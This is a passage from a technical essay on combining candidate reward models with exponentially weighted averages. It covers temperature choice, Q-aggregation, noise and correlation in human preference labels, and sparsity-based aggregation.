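More candidates can make the failure nearly certain. Lecué and Mendelson construct a set of M candidates, where M grows slightly faster than √n. At low temperatures, with probability approaching one, the weighted average has excess risk at least of order √(log M / n), and nearly all the weight sits on a single candidate whose own excess risk is at least of order 1/√n. This happens because, among many slightly inferior candidates, one will probably do best on this particular dataset by luck.

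Dai, Rigollet and Zhang (2012) show in *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* that the difficulty remains under fixed design. They give an example with at least four candidates in which, with a probability of at least 7%, the excess risk is at least σ²/(4√n) for every temperature T up to 2σ²√n / log(8√n). With 2,000 observations, this range extends to 15σ² and includes the usual choice of 4σ². The lower bound on the excess is then 0.0056σ², twice the bound on the expected excess for four candidates at T = 4σ². With at least 8√n candidates and enough data, they can construct the same failure at every temperature, with a probability of at least 6%.

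### The Bernstein condition

These failures need candidates that nearly tie in risk while making very different predictions. The Bernstein condition excludes that combination. Write ℓ_f for the loss of candidate f on a random observation, and f* for the best candidate. The condition, in its simplest form, is that some constant B satisfies

E[(ℓ_f − ℓ_f*)²] ≤ B (R(f) − R(f*)) for every candidate f.

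A candidate whose average loss is close to the best candidate's must then have nearly the same loss as the best on most observations. In the two-candidate example, the losses always differ by 1, so the left side is 1 and a gap of 0.01 in average loss requires B to be at least 100. In Lecué and Mendelson's version, the smallest possible B is √n/2, which grows without limit as n increases.

With squared loss and bounded values, the condition holds with a B that doesn't depend on n if the true regression function is among the candidates. Lecué and Mendelson show that low temperatures are then harmless. Combined with earlier work by Audibert and Catoni on high temperatures, their result implies that any fixed T gives an excess risk of order (T + 1) log M / n, both in expectation and with high probability. Poor candidates add little to the excess risk, because the log M becomes roughly the logarithm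 of the number of candidates close to the best.

But selection also achieves fast rates under this condition, so the assumption that lets exponential weights succeed removes most of the theoretical reason to prefer them.

Candidate reward models probably don't satisfy the condition with a small B. Suppose two of them disagree on 10% of comparisons and their error rates differ by 0.3 percentage points. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the left side is 0.10 and the gap is 0.003, so B must be at least 33. The bound on the excess risk grows in proportion to B, so a B this large matters with a few thousand comparisons.

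Lecué and Mendelson concluded that exponential weighting schemes "simply should not be used" for this problem without the Bernstein condition. Their reasons were that the method performs poorly with constant probability over a wide range of temperatures, and that it can perform poorly even in expectation if the temperature is too low.

### The theorem of July 2026

Their lower bounds left open whether a high enough constant temperature would make the average optimal at least in expectation, in random design and without the Bernstein condition. They suspected it would. Until 2026 the closest result was for the progressive mixture, which computes an exponentially weighted average after each of 0, 1, ..., n observations and then averages the n + 1 results.

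Høgsgaard and colleagues settled the question in July 2026. For squared loss with predictions and labels in [0, 1], any fixed T of at least 4 gives an expected excess risk of at most

T log M / (n + 1),

for every distribution and every set of M candidates. On a range [0, b] the threshold becomes 4b². A version of the theorem covers other losses that are bounded, strongly convex and limited in slope, with a different threshold.

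The proof uses a leave-one-out argument:

1. Take n + 1 observations. Since they are exchangeable, the expected error on a new observation equals the average error on each of the n + 1 when the weights come from the other n.
2. Let p_j be the weight of candidate j computed from all n + 1 observations. Removing observation i multiplies p_j by exp(ℓ_ij / T), up to normalisation, where ℓ_ij is the candidate's loss on that observation. This shifts weight towards the candidates that do badly on exactly the observation they are about to predict.
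3. A lemma shows that if T ≥ 4, the gain from averaging covers the damage. The squared error of the shifted average on observation i is at most Σ_j p_j ℓ_ij, the average of the candidates' losses under the unshifted weights.
4. Adding this up over all the observations bounds the total error by Σ_j p_j S_j, where S_j is candidate j's total loss. Because the p_j are exponential weights, this sum is at most min_j S_j + T log M.
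5. Dividing by n + 1 and taking expectations gives the theorem.

A small example shows why the lemma requires T to be large enough. Suppose two candidates have equal weights and predict 0 and 1 when the answer is 0, so their average loss is 0.5. At T = 4, the shift raises the worse candidate's weight from 0.5 to 0.56, and the average's squared error is 0.32. At T = 0.5, the weight rises to 0.88 and the squared error is 0.78, which breaks the inequality. The 4 arises because the proof requires exp(v²/T)/(v + r) to decrease in v for all v and r between 0 and 1. This holds when 2v(v + r) ≤ T, and the left side can be as large as 4.

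A cruder argument would bound the shifted error by e^(1/T) times the unshifted average loss. At T = 4, the factor in front of the best candidate's risk would be 1.28, so the inequality would not be sharp. Høgsgaard and colleagues credit exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5 for the idea of the proof, specifically the squared-loss lemma.

With a few thousand held-out comparisons, the guaranteed advantage of exponential weights over selection is much smaller than the thirtyfold difference between the rates (0.032 and 0.001) once the theorem's constant is included. Jean-Yves Audibert's *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) gives a lower bound for selectors with an explicit constant. Rescaled to the range [0, 1], with M = 8 and n = 2,000, every selector has an expected excess risk of at least 0.0048 on some problem. The new upper bound for exponential weights at T = 4 is 0.0042. With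 200,000 observations, the two bounds are 0.00048 and 0.000042, so the guaranteed advantage grows from almost nothing to a factor of about 12.

The guarantee is lost if the temperature T grows with the amount of data n. Suppose the answer is always 0, one candidate predicts 0, and the other M − 1 all predict a, with a² = T log(M − 1)/n. Each bad candidate then has 1/(M − 1) times the weight of the good one, so together they hold half the total. The average predicts a/2, and its excess risk is T log(M − 1)/(4n) in every dataset. This has the optimal order if T is constant, but not if T grows with n. A prior that treated the identical candidates as one would avoid this particular failure. For T above a constant times √n / log n, Høgsgaard and colleagues adapt the example so that the excess risk is certain to be at least 1/(4√n).

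For squared loss on [0, 1] in random design, without the Bernstein condition, the results fit together as follows:

| Temperature | Optimal order in expectation? | Optimal order with high probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Below a small constant, including selection | No | No |
| Between that constant and 4 | Unknown | No |
| Fixed, 4 or higher | Yes: at most T log M / (n + 1) | No |
| Growing with n | No | No |

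### Guarantees for a single dataset

The right-hand column matters to a developer who collects one held-out set, computes the weights once and trains one policy. In the two-candidate example at T = 4, the expected result was good because a minority of datasets had very large gains. A developer whose dataset misleadingly favours B does not benefit from those gains. A high-probability guarantee limits the excess risk to order log(M/δ)/n for all but a fraction δ of datasets.

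The progressive mixture also lacks a high-probability guarantee of the optimal order. Audibert showed that with just two constant candidates, predicting 1 and −1, its excess risk can be of order √(log n / n) with a probability that shrinks only polynomially in n. That probability is far too large for such a guarantee, although it is small enough that the expected excess risk remains of order 1/n.

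Exponential weights do satisfy a weaker inequality with high probability, as *Aggregation of Affine Estimators* (Dai, Rigollet and colleagues, 2013) proves for fixed design. In this inequality, the best candidate's risk is multiplied by 1 + 128σ²/(3T), where the temperature T must be at least 64σ². Reducing this factor to 1.1 requires a temperature of about 427σ². With eight candidates and 2,000 observations, the remainder at 95% confidence would then be over 3σ², which is too large for the bound to be useful.

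Montuelle and Le Pennec (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation of affine estimators*, remove the extra factor by adding a penalty to each candidate's measured loss before computing the weights. Their result requires only T > 4σ². But for candidates that are already finished, the penalty grows with the squared size of their predictions, so at a fixed temperature the penalty per observation doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate.

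### The star algorithm and Q-aggregation

Audibert designed the star algorithm to get the optimal order both in expectation and with high probability. It finds the best-fitting candidate, then considers every mixture of that candidate with one other, in any proportion, and returns the mixture that fits the data best. It is named after the shape of the set it searches, which is made up of line segments from one point to all the others. It has no temperature to set. For values between −B and B, Audibert proves that with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most 600B² log(M/δ)/n. The constant is so large that the bound is uninformative for a dataset of 2,000 observations, but he attributes its size to an intricate proof rather than to the algorithm.

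Q-aggregation, which Rigollet introduced and Dai and colleagues extended to arbitrary priors, searches over all possible weights. It chooses the weights λ that minimise

(1 − ν) L(f_λ) + ν Σ λ_j L_j + (T/n) Σ λ_j log(1/π_j),

where L(f_λ) is the measured loss of the weighted average itself, L_j is that of candidate j, and ν is a number between 0 and 1, such as 1/2. Exponential weights take account only of the individual losses L_j. Using only L(f_λ) would go too far the other way. Dai and colleagues show that with √n or more candidates, the weights that minimise L(f_λ) alone can overfit, with an excess risk of at least σ²/√(48n) in more than a quarter of datasets. Q-aggregation combines the two criteria. With a uniform prior the last term is constant, and the temperature drops out.

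In the two-candidate example, Q-aggregation with ν = 1/2 gives A a weight of 3/2 − 2q, where q is A's error rate in the data. Suppose that, by chance, q is two standard deviations too high, at 51.5% instead of 49.5%. Q-aggregation still gives A a weight of 0.47, and the average has a risk of 0.25. On the same data, exponential weights at T = 4 give A a weight of less than one in a hundred million, and the risk is 0.505.

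Lecué and Rigollet (2013), in *Optimal learning with Q-aggregation*, prove the guarantee in random design for bounded predictions and losses that are strongly convex and limited in slope. With probability at least 1 − e^(−x), the risk is at most

min_j [R(f_j) + (T/n) log(1/π_j)] + 2Tx/n,

provided T is large enough. The bound without the last term holds in expectation. The constants are again a weakness. For squared loss on [−1, 1] with ν = 1/2, their condition requires T to exceed 320 in the bound, even though a developer with a uniform prior never has to use that number.

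The constants are better in fixed design, where a version of Q-aggregation in *Aggregation of Affine Estimators* has an excess risk of at most 16σ² log(M/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. For eight candidates, 2,000 observations and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.041σ². Of the methods that Høgsgaard and colleagues compared in their September paper, only Q-aggregation combined this worst-case guarantee with the exponentially fast convergence that selection has on any fixed problem. The star algorithm lacks this fast convergence.

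Q-aggregation has no closed formula for its weights, but the minimisation is convex and easy for a handful of candidates. Dai and colleagues solve it with a greedy algorithm that adds one candidate at a time. In fixed design, they can stop after two steps and keep the optimal order, so a developer would have to run only two reward models on each response instead of all M. With a uniform prior, those two steps reproduce the star algorithm.

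## Setting the temperature from noise in preference labels

For Gaussian noise of variance σ², the guarantee for exponential weights holds at every temperature T of at least 4σ². Setting T to four times the measured noise variance in preference labels doesn't secure this guarantee, because the labels take only two values, their variance differs from pair to pair, and much of the variation in them isn't independent noise.

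### Where the factor of four comes from

Exponential weights with temperature T are the Bayesian weights under a phantom model whose Gaussian noise has variance T/2. If the label noise has variance σ², the Bayesian temperature is therefore T = 2σ². The theorem assumes a temperature at least twice as high, T ≥ 4σ².

Dalalyan and Tsybakov's proof compares the gain from averaging with an error that noisy labels introduce. Let V be the weighted variance of the candidates' predictions, averaged over the data. Averaging lowers the squared error by V compared with drawing one candidate at random according to the weights. But the same labels are used to set the weights and measure the error. If noise pushes a label up, candidates that predict high values there gain weight, which moves the average towards the noisy label. The measured error is therefore too low by 4σ²V/T in expectation, where σ² is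 the variance of the label noise and T is the temperature. The gain from averaging offsets this underestimate when T is at least 4σ². At the Bayesian temperature of 2σ², the underestimate is twice the gain, so the proof fails, although the average may still predict well.

### Applying the rule to binary labels

A label is 1 if the labeller preferred response a and 0 otherwise, and each candidate predicts the probability of a 1. If the true probability is p, the label's variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good, 0.20 when their rewards differ by 1, and 0.045 when they differ by 3.

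Two independent annotators disagree about a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of the label, so the average variance is half the rate of disagreement. The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies an average variance of about 0.14. The Gaussian rule would then give T = 0.27 for Bayes and T = 0.55 for the theorem. With the largest possible variance, 1/4, it would give 0.5 and 1.

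None of these temperatures has a proof behind it. Dalalyan and Tsybakov prove their bound in three ways, each with its own condition on the noise:

- The proof described above excludes errors that can take only two values.
- Another requires that adding some independent variable to the noise merely stretches its distribution by a factor of 1 + 1/n, which is impossible for binary labels.
- The third covers symmetric errors no larger than b, for T ≥ 4b²(1 + 1/n) + 2L², where L limits how far the candidates are from the truth.

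Errors in binary labels are symmetric only when p = 1/2. When p = 0.9, for example, the error is +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise. When p = 1/2, b and L are both at most 1/2 and the third condition gives a temperature of about 1.5, but this holds only for a dataset in which every label is a fair coin toss.

The theorem that Høgsgaard and colleagues proved in 2026 does cover binary labels. Its threshold is 4b² for labels and predictions between 0 and b. This depends only on their range, so for probabilities the threshold is 4 even if the labels contain no noise. The example with two candidates whose predictions differ on every input shows why noise alone is a poor guide. The correct answer was always 0, so σ² = 0 and the Gaussian rule would lead to selection, which did worse than the average. The randomness came from which inputs were drawn. The Gaussian rule doesn't account for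 this because it applies to fixed design, where error is measured only on the given inputs.

A developer therefore can't justify T = 1 on the grounds that the variance of a binary label never exceeds 1/4. T = 1 may still be a good choice, but the key inequality in the 2026 proof can fail at that temperature. In the earlier example with two equally weighted candidates, the average's squared error at T = 1 is 0.53, above the limit of 0.50.

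Temperatures for squared loss and log loss are also on different scales. For pairs near 50%, a gap in log loss is about twice the corresponding gap in squared loss, so T = 4 for squared loss acts like T = 8 for log loss. Over 2,000 comparisons, an average log-loss gap of 0.002 gives odds of 55 to 1 in favour of the better-fitting model at the Bayesian temperature (T = 1), but only about 1.6 to 1 at T = 8. The theorem covers averages of predicted probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a developer who averages rewards.

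### Log loss and mixability

For log loss the Bayesian temperature is T = 1, with no noise variance to estimate, because a binary label's probability also fixes its variance. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, connect this temperature to a property that Vovk called mixability. A loss is η-mixable if, for any weighted set of predictions, some single prediction z satisfies

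Σ_j w_j exp(−η ℓ(z_j, y)) ≤ exp(−η ℓ(z, y)) for every possible outcome y.

Here η corresponds to 1/T. With log loss and η = 1, each exponential is the probability that a candidate gave to the outcome. The averaged probability therefore satisfies the mixability condition with equality, so log loss is 1-mixable.

A short proof shows that T = 1 works. Suppose a developer predicts the labels one at a time with averaged probabilities and updates the weights after each label. The product of the probabilities given to the actual labels equals the mean, over the M candidates, of the probability each gave to the whole sequence. That mean is at least 1/M times the best candidate's probability. Taking negative logarithms shows that the total log loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most log M. With eight candidates, the excess is at most 2.08 in total, or about 0.001 per comparison over 2,000 comparisons.

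The bound holds for any sequence of labels, including carelessly assigned or correlated ones. Independence matters only when extending the result to new comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the progressive mixture's expected excess risk is at most log M/(n + 1). This argument does not give the same bound for the final weights used alone.

### Averaging rewards needs a higher temperature

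A developer may average rewards instead of probabilities to be sure of having a score for each response, but the mixability inequality at T = 1 can then fail. Suppose two candidates have equal weight, and their reward gaps (the reward of the response the labeller preferred minus that of the other) are −5 and 0. Averaging their probabilities gives the labeller's choice a probability of 25%, for a log loss of 1.37. Averaging their rewards gives a gap of −2.5, for a log loss of 2.58, because the first candidate's confident mistake pulls the average down. If the labeller had preferred the other response, averaging rewards would have given the lower loss (0.08 against 0.29), but mixability requires the inequality to hold for both labels.

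Plain averaging of scores works if the loss ℓ has a stronger property, exp-concavity, which means that exp(−ℓ/T) is a concave function of the score. If z is the reward gap in favour of the preferred response, log loss satisfies this at z when 1/T is at most exp(z). If gaps can lie anywhere between −B and B, the worst case is z = −B, so T must be at least exp(B). Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi (2020), in *Efficient Improper Learning for Online Logistic Regression*, point out that only gaps close to −B require such a high temperature. Elsewhere the loss curves enough to allow a much lower one.

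The theorem by Høgsgaard and colleagues also covers averaged rewards when the weights are computed once from all the comparisons. It requires (s²/T) exp(ℓ_max/T) ≤ μ/2, where s is the steepest slope of the loss, ℓ_max is its largest value and μ is its smallest curvature. For log loss, this condition requires an even higher temperature.

Rigollet (2012), in *Kullback-Leibler Aggregation and Misspecified Generalized Linear Models*, avoids choosing a temperature. The method picks the weights λ that minimise

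Σ_j λ_j L_j + L(r̄_λ),

where L_j is candidate j's log loss and L(r̄_λ) is the log loss of the averaged reward. This is Q-aggregation with ν = 1/2 and a uniform prior, but with log loss in place of squared loss. The assumption about noise is trivially true for binary labels, because any variable with two values has a Bernoulli distribution. The comparisons must be independent, but no candidate has to be true. In fixed design, Rigollet bounds the expected excess risk by a multiple of log M/n, and the same multiple of log(M/δ)/n holds with probability 1 − δ.

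The multiple still depends on the size of the reward gaps. It equals 8 × 1/4, divided by the smallest label variance that an averaged reward can predict. The three results compare as follows, with each number multiplying roughly log M/n in the bound:

| Largest reward gap | Preference at that gap | Exp-concavity (T) | Høgsgaard and colleagues (T) | Rigollet (no temperature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
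| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 | 43 | 44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 | 302 | 301 |

With eight candidates and 2,000 comparisons, (log M)/n is about 0.001. For gaps up to 5, the bounds on the excess risk therefore lie between 0.15 and 0.31. Such bounds are nearly useless, since a coin toss has a log loss of only 0.69. The temperatures are also so high that the data have little effect on the weights. At T = 43, the three models with losses of 0.600, 0.602 and 0.610 would get weights of 0.39, 0.36 and 0.25.

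These are sufficient conditions, and T = 1 or T = 4 may work well for averaged rewards in practice. Jézéquel and colleagues cite a lower bound with a similar implication. While n is at most of order exp(B), any method restricted to linear scoring functions can have a total excess loss of order B^(2/3) n^(1/3). But this loss is measured against the best of infinitely many linear functions, so the bound doesn't show that averaging a few trained reward models needs a temperature of exp(B). Their own algorithm avoids the exponential factor by letting its scoring function depend on the input being scored. Applied to comparisons, this could again produce preferences that no reward function matches.

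### How noisy the labels are

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators sided with the majority 63% of the time on average in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries, all labelled by humans. Chance inflates these figures when there are few annotators per comparison. Three annotators choosing at random would side with their own majority 75% of the time on average, and four would do so 69% of the time. HelpSteer2 has 3.5 annotators per comparison, so its 74% is close to what chance alone would produce. MultiPref has four, so its 63% is below chance, probably because of how ties were counted or which pairs were included. The Reddit comparisons have seven or eight annotators each, for whom chance would give about 65%, so the 84% reflects real agreement.

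Estimates of outright label errors vary even more. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. A model that guessed at random would contradict about half of all labels, so the two highest figures may partly reflect how hard those preferences are to predict. Pan and colleagues also argue that labels are wrong more often when the prompt or response is complex or ambiguous.

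Even random label flips bias the comparison between candidates, as well as adding variance. Suppose labellers click the wrong button 10% of the time, and the true reward gap between two responses is 5. The better response is then chosen 89% of the time instead of 99.3%. A candidate that gives the correct gap has an expected log loss of 0.53 on this pair, while one that gives a gap of 2.1 has a loss of 0.34. Log loss therefore favours the candidate that understates large differences. Multiplying each candidate's scores by a constant corrects this only partly, because flips shrink a gap of 5 by 57% and a gap of 1 by 22%. The temperature can't correct it either, since it only controls how strongly the weights depend on the measured losses.

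The problem is worst when most labels are wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of comparisons in one simulated robot-hand dataset and 55% in another. With such labels, a candidate reward model that ranks everything backwards can fit better than the correct one, and more data shifts weight towards it at any fixed temperature.

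Some of these labellers may have judged by something other than the reward collected. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare stretches of driving in a simple game, which can be judged by total reward or by how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones. Training people to use one of these standards brought their answers close to it, and changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings. Games with many steps differ from single chatbot replies, but the result suggests that a noise level measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

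### Annotators who contradict themselves

Comparing repeated judgements by the same person separates that person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same annotator, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as a conflict. They found conflicts in 19.9% of such pairs in the PRISM dataset and 35.7% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

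The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem because four of its seven prompt pairs actually differed in harmfulness. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Both datasets contain ratings, so these rates don't translate directly into error rates for comparisons.

More important for the temperature, the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless annotators do tend to err in the same direction, their errors don't cancel as the data grow, and a higher temperature only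 slows the shift of weight towards candidates that share the bias.

### Correlated comparisons

In Sun and colleagues' interpretation of the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses must be drawn independently for each comparison. But real annotators label many comparisons, and one who likes long answers will probably like them throughout.

Survey statisticians account for such clusters with the design effect, the factor by which the variance of an average exceeds its value for independent data. If each annotator labels m comparisons and any two labels from the same annotator have correlation ρ, this factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 comparisons per annotator and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 2,000 comparisons from 100 annotators carry about as much information as 690 independent ones.

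The weights depend on n and T only through n/T, so a developer can allow for this by multiplying T by 2.9. In the three-model example, raising T from 1 to 2.9 would reduce the odds between the two best models from 55:1 to about 4:1. By the same calculation, with a correlation of 0.1, the 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine responses are equivalent to only eight independent ones.

This heuristic gives the total losses roughly the right variance, but the theorems assume independence, and no one has shown that their guarantees hold after the correction. The relevant ρ is the correlation between differences in the candidates' losses, which varies between pairs of candidates. If two candidates differ mainly in how much they reward length, and annotators differ in their taste for length, ρ will be high. It may be near zero for two candidates that differ in unrelated ways, so no single temperature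 suits every pair. A developer can at least estimate the factor for the leading candidates by computing the average difference in loss for each annotator and checking how much more these averages vary than they would if the comparisons were independent.

Correlation across the whole workforce would be more damaging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing working conditions could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it. If every pair of labels had a correlation of even ρ = 0.01, 2,000 comparisons would be worth only 95 independent ones, and no number of comparisons would be worth more than 100.

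### Groups that want different things

Labels can also look noisy when every annotator is consistent. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer response a and 40% always prefer response b. The variance of a label from a random annotator is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, almost the maximum. With one label per annotator, the data look the same as if each annotator chose a at random with probability 0.6. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because their answers would match their first ones every time if their preferences were fixed, but 52% of the time if each choice were random.

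Exponential weights treat this disagreement as uncertainty about which candidate is right. If the same split runs through all the comparisons, and candidate A predicts the majority's choice with 90% confidence while candidate B predicts the minority's with equal confidence, their average log losses are 0.98 and 1.42. After only 20 comparisons, the odds at T = 1 are more than 6,500 to 1 in favour of A, so the minority's view has almost no weight in the average. Mixing the two predictions 60 to 40 would give a loss of 0.67, far lower than either candidate alone.

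Halpern and colleagues designed pairwise calibrated rewards for such splits. They choose a set of reward functions and weights so that, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the example, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on A and B achieve this exactly. A developer then trains a separate policy on each reward function, and can show users answers from several policies, let users choose one, or draw a policy at random according to the weights.

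A number of reward functions proportional to 1/ε is provably enough to bring the mean squared calibration error down to ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so the training method is a heuristic that fits one reward model to the vote shares, trains the next on the remaining error, and refits all the weights after each addition. Across four datasets, two to four reward models often had a lower calibration error on new prompts than the best possible single reward that always sides with the majority. The gains tapered off at around six models.

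That benchmark counts a single reward as giving 100% of the votes to its preferred response. A Bradley–Terry reward with a gap of 0.41 would predict the 60% share, so one reward function can describe the split. But optimising that function wouldn't preserve the split, because best-of-K would choose a over b every time. The method also needs several annotators per comparison. Infinitely many sets of reward functions can match the same vote shares, so the functions it finds need not correspond to real groups. The method doesn't address overoptimisation directly, since each policy still optimises a single imperfect reward.

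### Choosing T from the data

If the temperature can't be set from the noise, the developer can choose it by testing several values on the data. In 2012 the statistician Peter Grünwald proposed SafeBayes for cases where none of the candidate models is true. It tries a range of temperatures from T = 1 upwards. For each one, it goes through the data in order, computes the weights from the earlier observations, and records the candidates' weighted average loss on the next observation. It then picks the temperature with the lowest total loss. Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen later showed that ordinary Bayesian regression can keep overfitting when the noise varies between data points but the model assumes it is constant. SafeBayes largely fixed this. Log loss on binary labels doesn't assume constant variance, so this failure doesn't carry over, but correlated labels and wrong probabilities can still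 make T = 1 too low.

Held-out tuning is simpler than SafeBayes. The developer computes weights at several temperatures from one part of the comparisons, measures the log loss of each averaged reward on another part, and keeps the temperature with the lowest loss. This tests the function that the policy will optimise, whereas SafeBayes in its basic form scores a reward model drawn at random according to the weights, so it does not measure the gain from averaging.

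The two methods can choose very different temperatures. In the example with two groups, the loss of a random draw is lowest when A has all the weight, so SafeBayes would choose a low temperature. The averaged reward does best with about 59% of the weight on A, which requires a temperature of nearly 1,200 with 1,000 comparisons and twice that with 2,000. A best temperature that keeps rising with the amount of data suggests that the candidates' errors offset one another. Q-aggregation or Rigollet's method is then a better tool, because both account for the loss of the average itself. Grünwald and van Ommen also studied a version of SafeBayes that scores the average of the models' parameters, and its closest equivalent here would score the averaged reward.

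Correlated comparisons can mislead both methods. If labels from one annotator appear on both sides of a split, or one after another in the SafeBayes sequence, weights that adapt quickly to that annotator's habits will seem to predict well, and the chosen temperature will be too low. The developer should therefore keep each annotator's comparisons together, and each prompt's. The chosen temperature will often be imprecise too, because averaging similar candidates gives nearly the same loss over a wide range of temperatures. Tuning also uses only part of the data, so recomputing the weights on all of it at the same T concentrates them further.

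No tuning method can detect a bias that is also present in the held-out labels. If annotators favour confident answers over correct ones, the temperature that gives the best predictions of their choices may be the one that gives the most weight to reward models that do the same.

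## Sparsity, and whether preferences have it

The guarantees for exponential weights compare the average with the best single candidate. But two or three candidates together may predict much better than any one alone, for example when each has learned something the others missed. Statisticians can also prove guarantees relative to the best combination, and the extra error they allow stays small if that combination is sparse, meaning it uses only a few of the available candidates or features. Whether human preferences are sparse in this sense is an empirical question, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the theory.

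### Averaging over subsets

The method that Rigollet and Tsybakov call sparsity pattern aggregation applies exponential weights to subsets of the M candidates:

1. For each of the 2^M subsets, fit a linear combination of its members to the labels by least squares.
2. Correct each fit's training error for its size by adding 2σ²s/n, where s is the number of candidates in the subset, not counting redundant ones.
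3. Give each subset a weight proportional to its prior times exp(−n × corrected error / T), with T = 4σ². The prior of a subset of size s is proportional to e^(−s) divided by the number of subsets of that size.
4. Average the fitted combinations with these weights.

The coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one, so a combination can cancel errors that no weighted average can remove. If candidate A's score is quality plus length, and candidate B's score is quality plus twice the length, then 2A − B equals quality alone. Every weighted average of A and B rewards length at least as much as A does.

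Write f_θ for the combination with coefficients θ, of which s are not zero. For fixed design with Gaussian noise, the expected risk is at most

R(f_θ) + 9σ² s log(eM/s)/n + 2σ²/n

for every θ at once, so the method competes with whichever combination offers the best trade between accuracy and size. Estimating s coefficients costs σ²s/n. The rest is the price of not knowing which subset to use, and comes from the familiar term (T/n) log(1/π). Alquier and Lounici (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian bounds for sparse regression estimation with exponential weights*, analyse nearly the same estimator and get a smaller constant, with 4 in place of 9 in front of the main logarithm.

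The bound holds however correlated the candidates are. The Lasso, a more common method, minimises squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients. Comparable guarantees for the Lasso need a "restricted eigenvalue" condition, which fails if two candidates make identical predictions on the data. Reward models that share a base model and a training set can make nearly identical predictions. Even with independent candidates, where the Lasso's theory applies, averaging over subsets did better in Rigollet and Tsybakov's simulations. With 200 candidates, 10 of them active, and 100 observations, the mean prediction error was 0.12 for a close variant of their method and 0.50 for the Lasso. Two other penalised methods, MC+ and SCAD, nearly matched the variant, with errors of 0.15 and 0.14.

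Computing the average exactly takes 256 fits for eight candidates and about a billion for thirty. For larger problems, Rigollet and Tsybakov use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves between subsets at random. At each step it proposes adding or removing one random candidate and accepts the change with probability min(1, new weight / old weight). The average of the fits it visits approximates the exact average. They ran 10,000 steps and discarded the first 3,000. In a typical run with 500 candidates, the algorithm found the right subset after about 2,000 steps. Alquier and Lounici put the practical limit of such Monte Carlo methods at around 5,000 variables.

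A developer with a handful of reward models doesn't need any of this. Ordinary least squares on all M candidates has an expected excess risk of at most σ²M/n, which is already tiny when M is small:

| Excess risk, in units of σ² | Least squares on everything | Rigollet and Tsybakov's bound | Alquier and Lounici's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 reward models, 2 active, 2,000 comparisons | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
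| 2,048 features, 20 active, 3,200 comparisons | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Sparsity starts to help when the number of items being combined is comparable to the number of preference comparisons. There are rarely that many reward models to combine, but a single reward model often has that many features.

The main theorem again doesn't cover binary preference labels, because their noise isn't Gaussian. Alquier and Lounici extend the result to other noise and to random design, with a bound that holds with high probability. They average over all coefficient vectors whose entries' absolute values sum to at most a chosen limit. But they assume that the noise is independent of the inputs, and the variance of a preference label depends on the pair. Their temperature is also very high, above 240 if the target function reaches 1. They describe the bound used to set it as rather pessimistic and suggest cross-validation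 instead.

### Few models or few features

"Preferences are sparse" can mean that a few of the candidate reward models are enough to predict them, or that people judge responses by a few features. Neither claim implies the other. One well-trained reward model may use thousands of features, and a preference that depends on three features may require three reward models if each has learned only one.

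Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, develop the theory for sparsity over features. They assume that the reward is a linear function of d known features, only s of which have non-zero coefficients, and that a rule such as Bradley–Terry generates the labels. They measure the mean squared error of the predicted reward gaps on the n compared pairs. The best possible rate is d/n without sparsity. With sparsity, it falls to s log(d/s)/n, the same order as in ordinary sparse regression, even though each comparison provides at most one bit of information. If 100 of 2,048 features matter, s log(d/s) is about 300, so sparsity would reduce the number of comparisons needed to roughly a seventh if the constants were equal.

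The estimator that achieves this rate has to search every subset of s features, which is infeasible. Adding a Lasso-style penalty to the log loss makes the problem easy to solve, with a rate of √(s log d / n) in general and s log d / n under a restricted eigenvalue condition. Only the rates are informative, because the constants are so large. For reward gaps of at most 1, the constant in the bound for the exhaustive search is about 1,280. With 100 active features out of 2,048, that bound would need roughly 390,000 comparisons to fall below 1, even though the squared error can never exceed 4.

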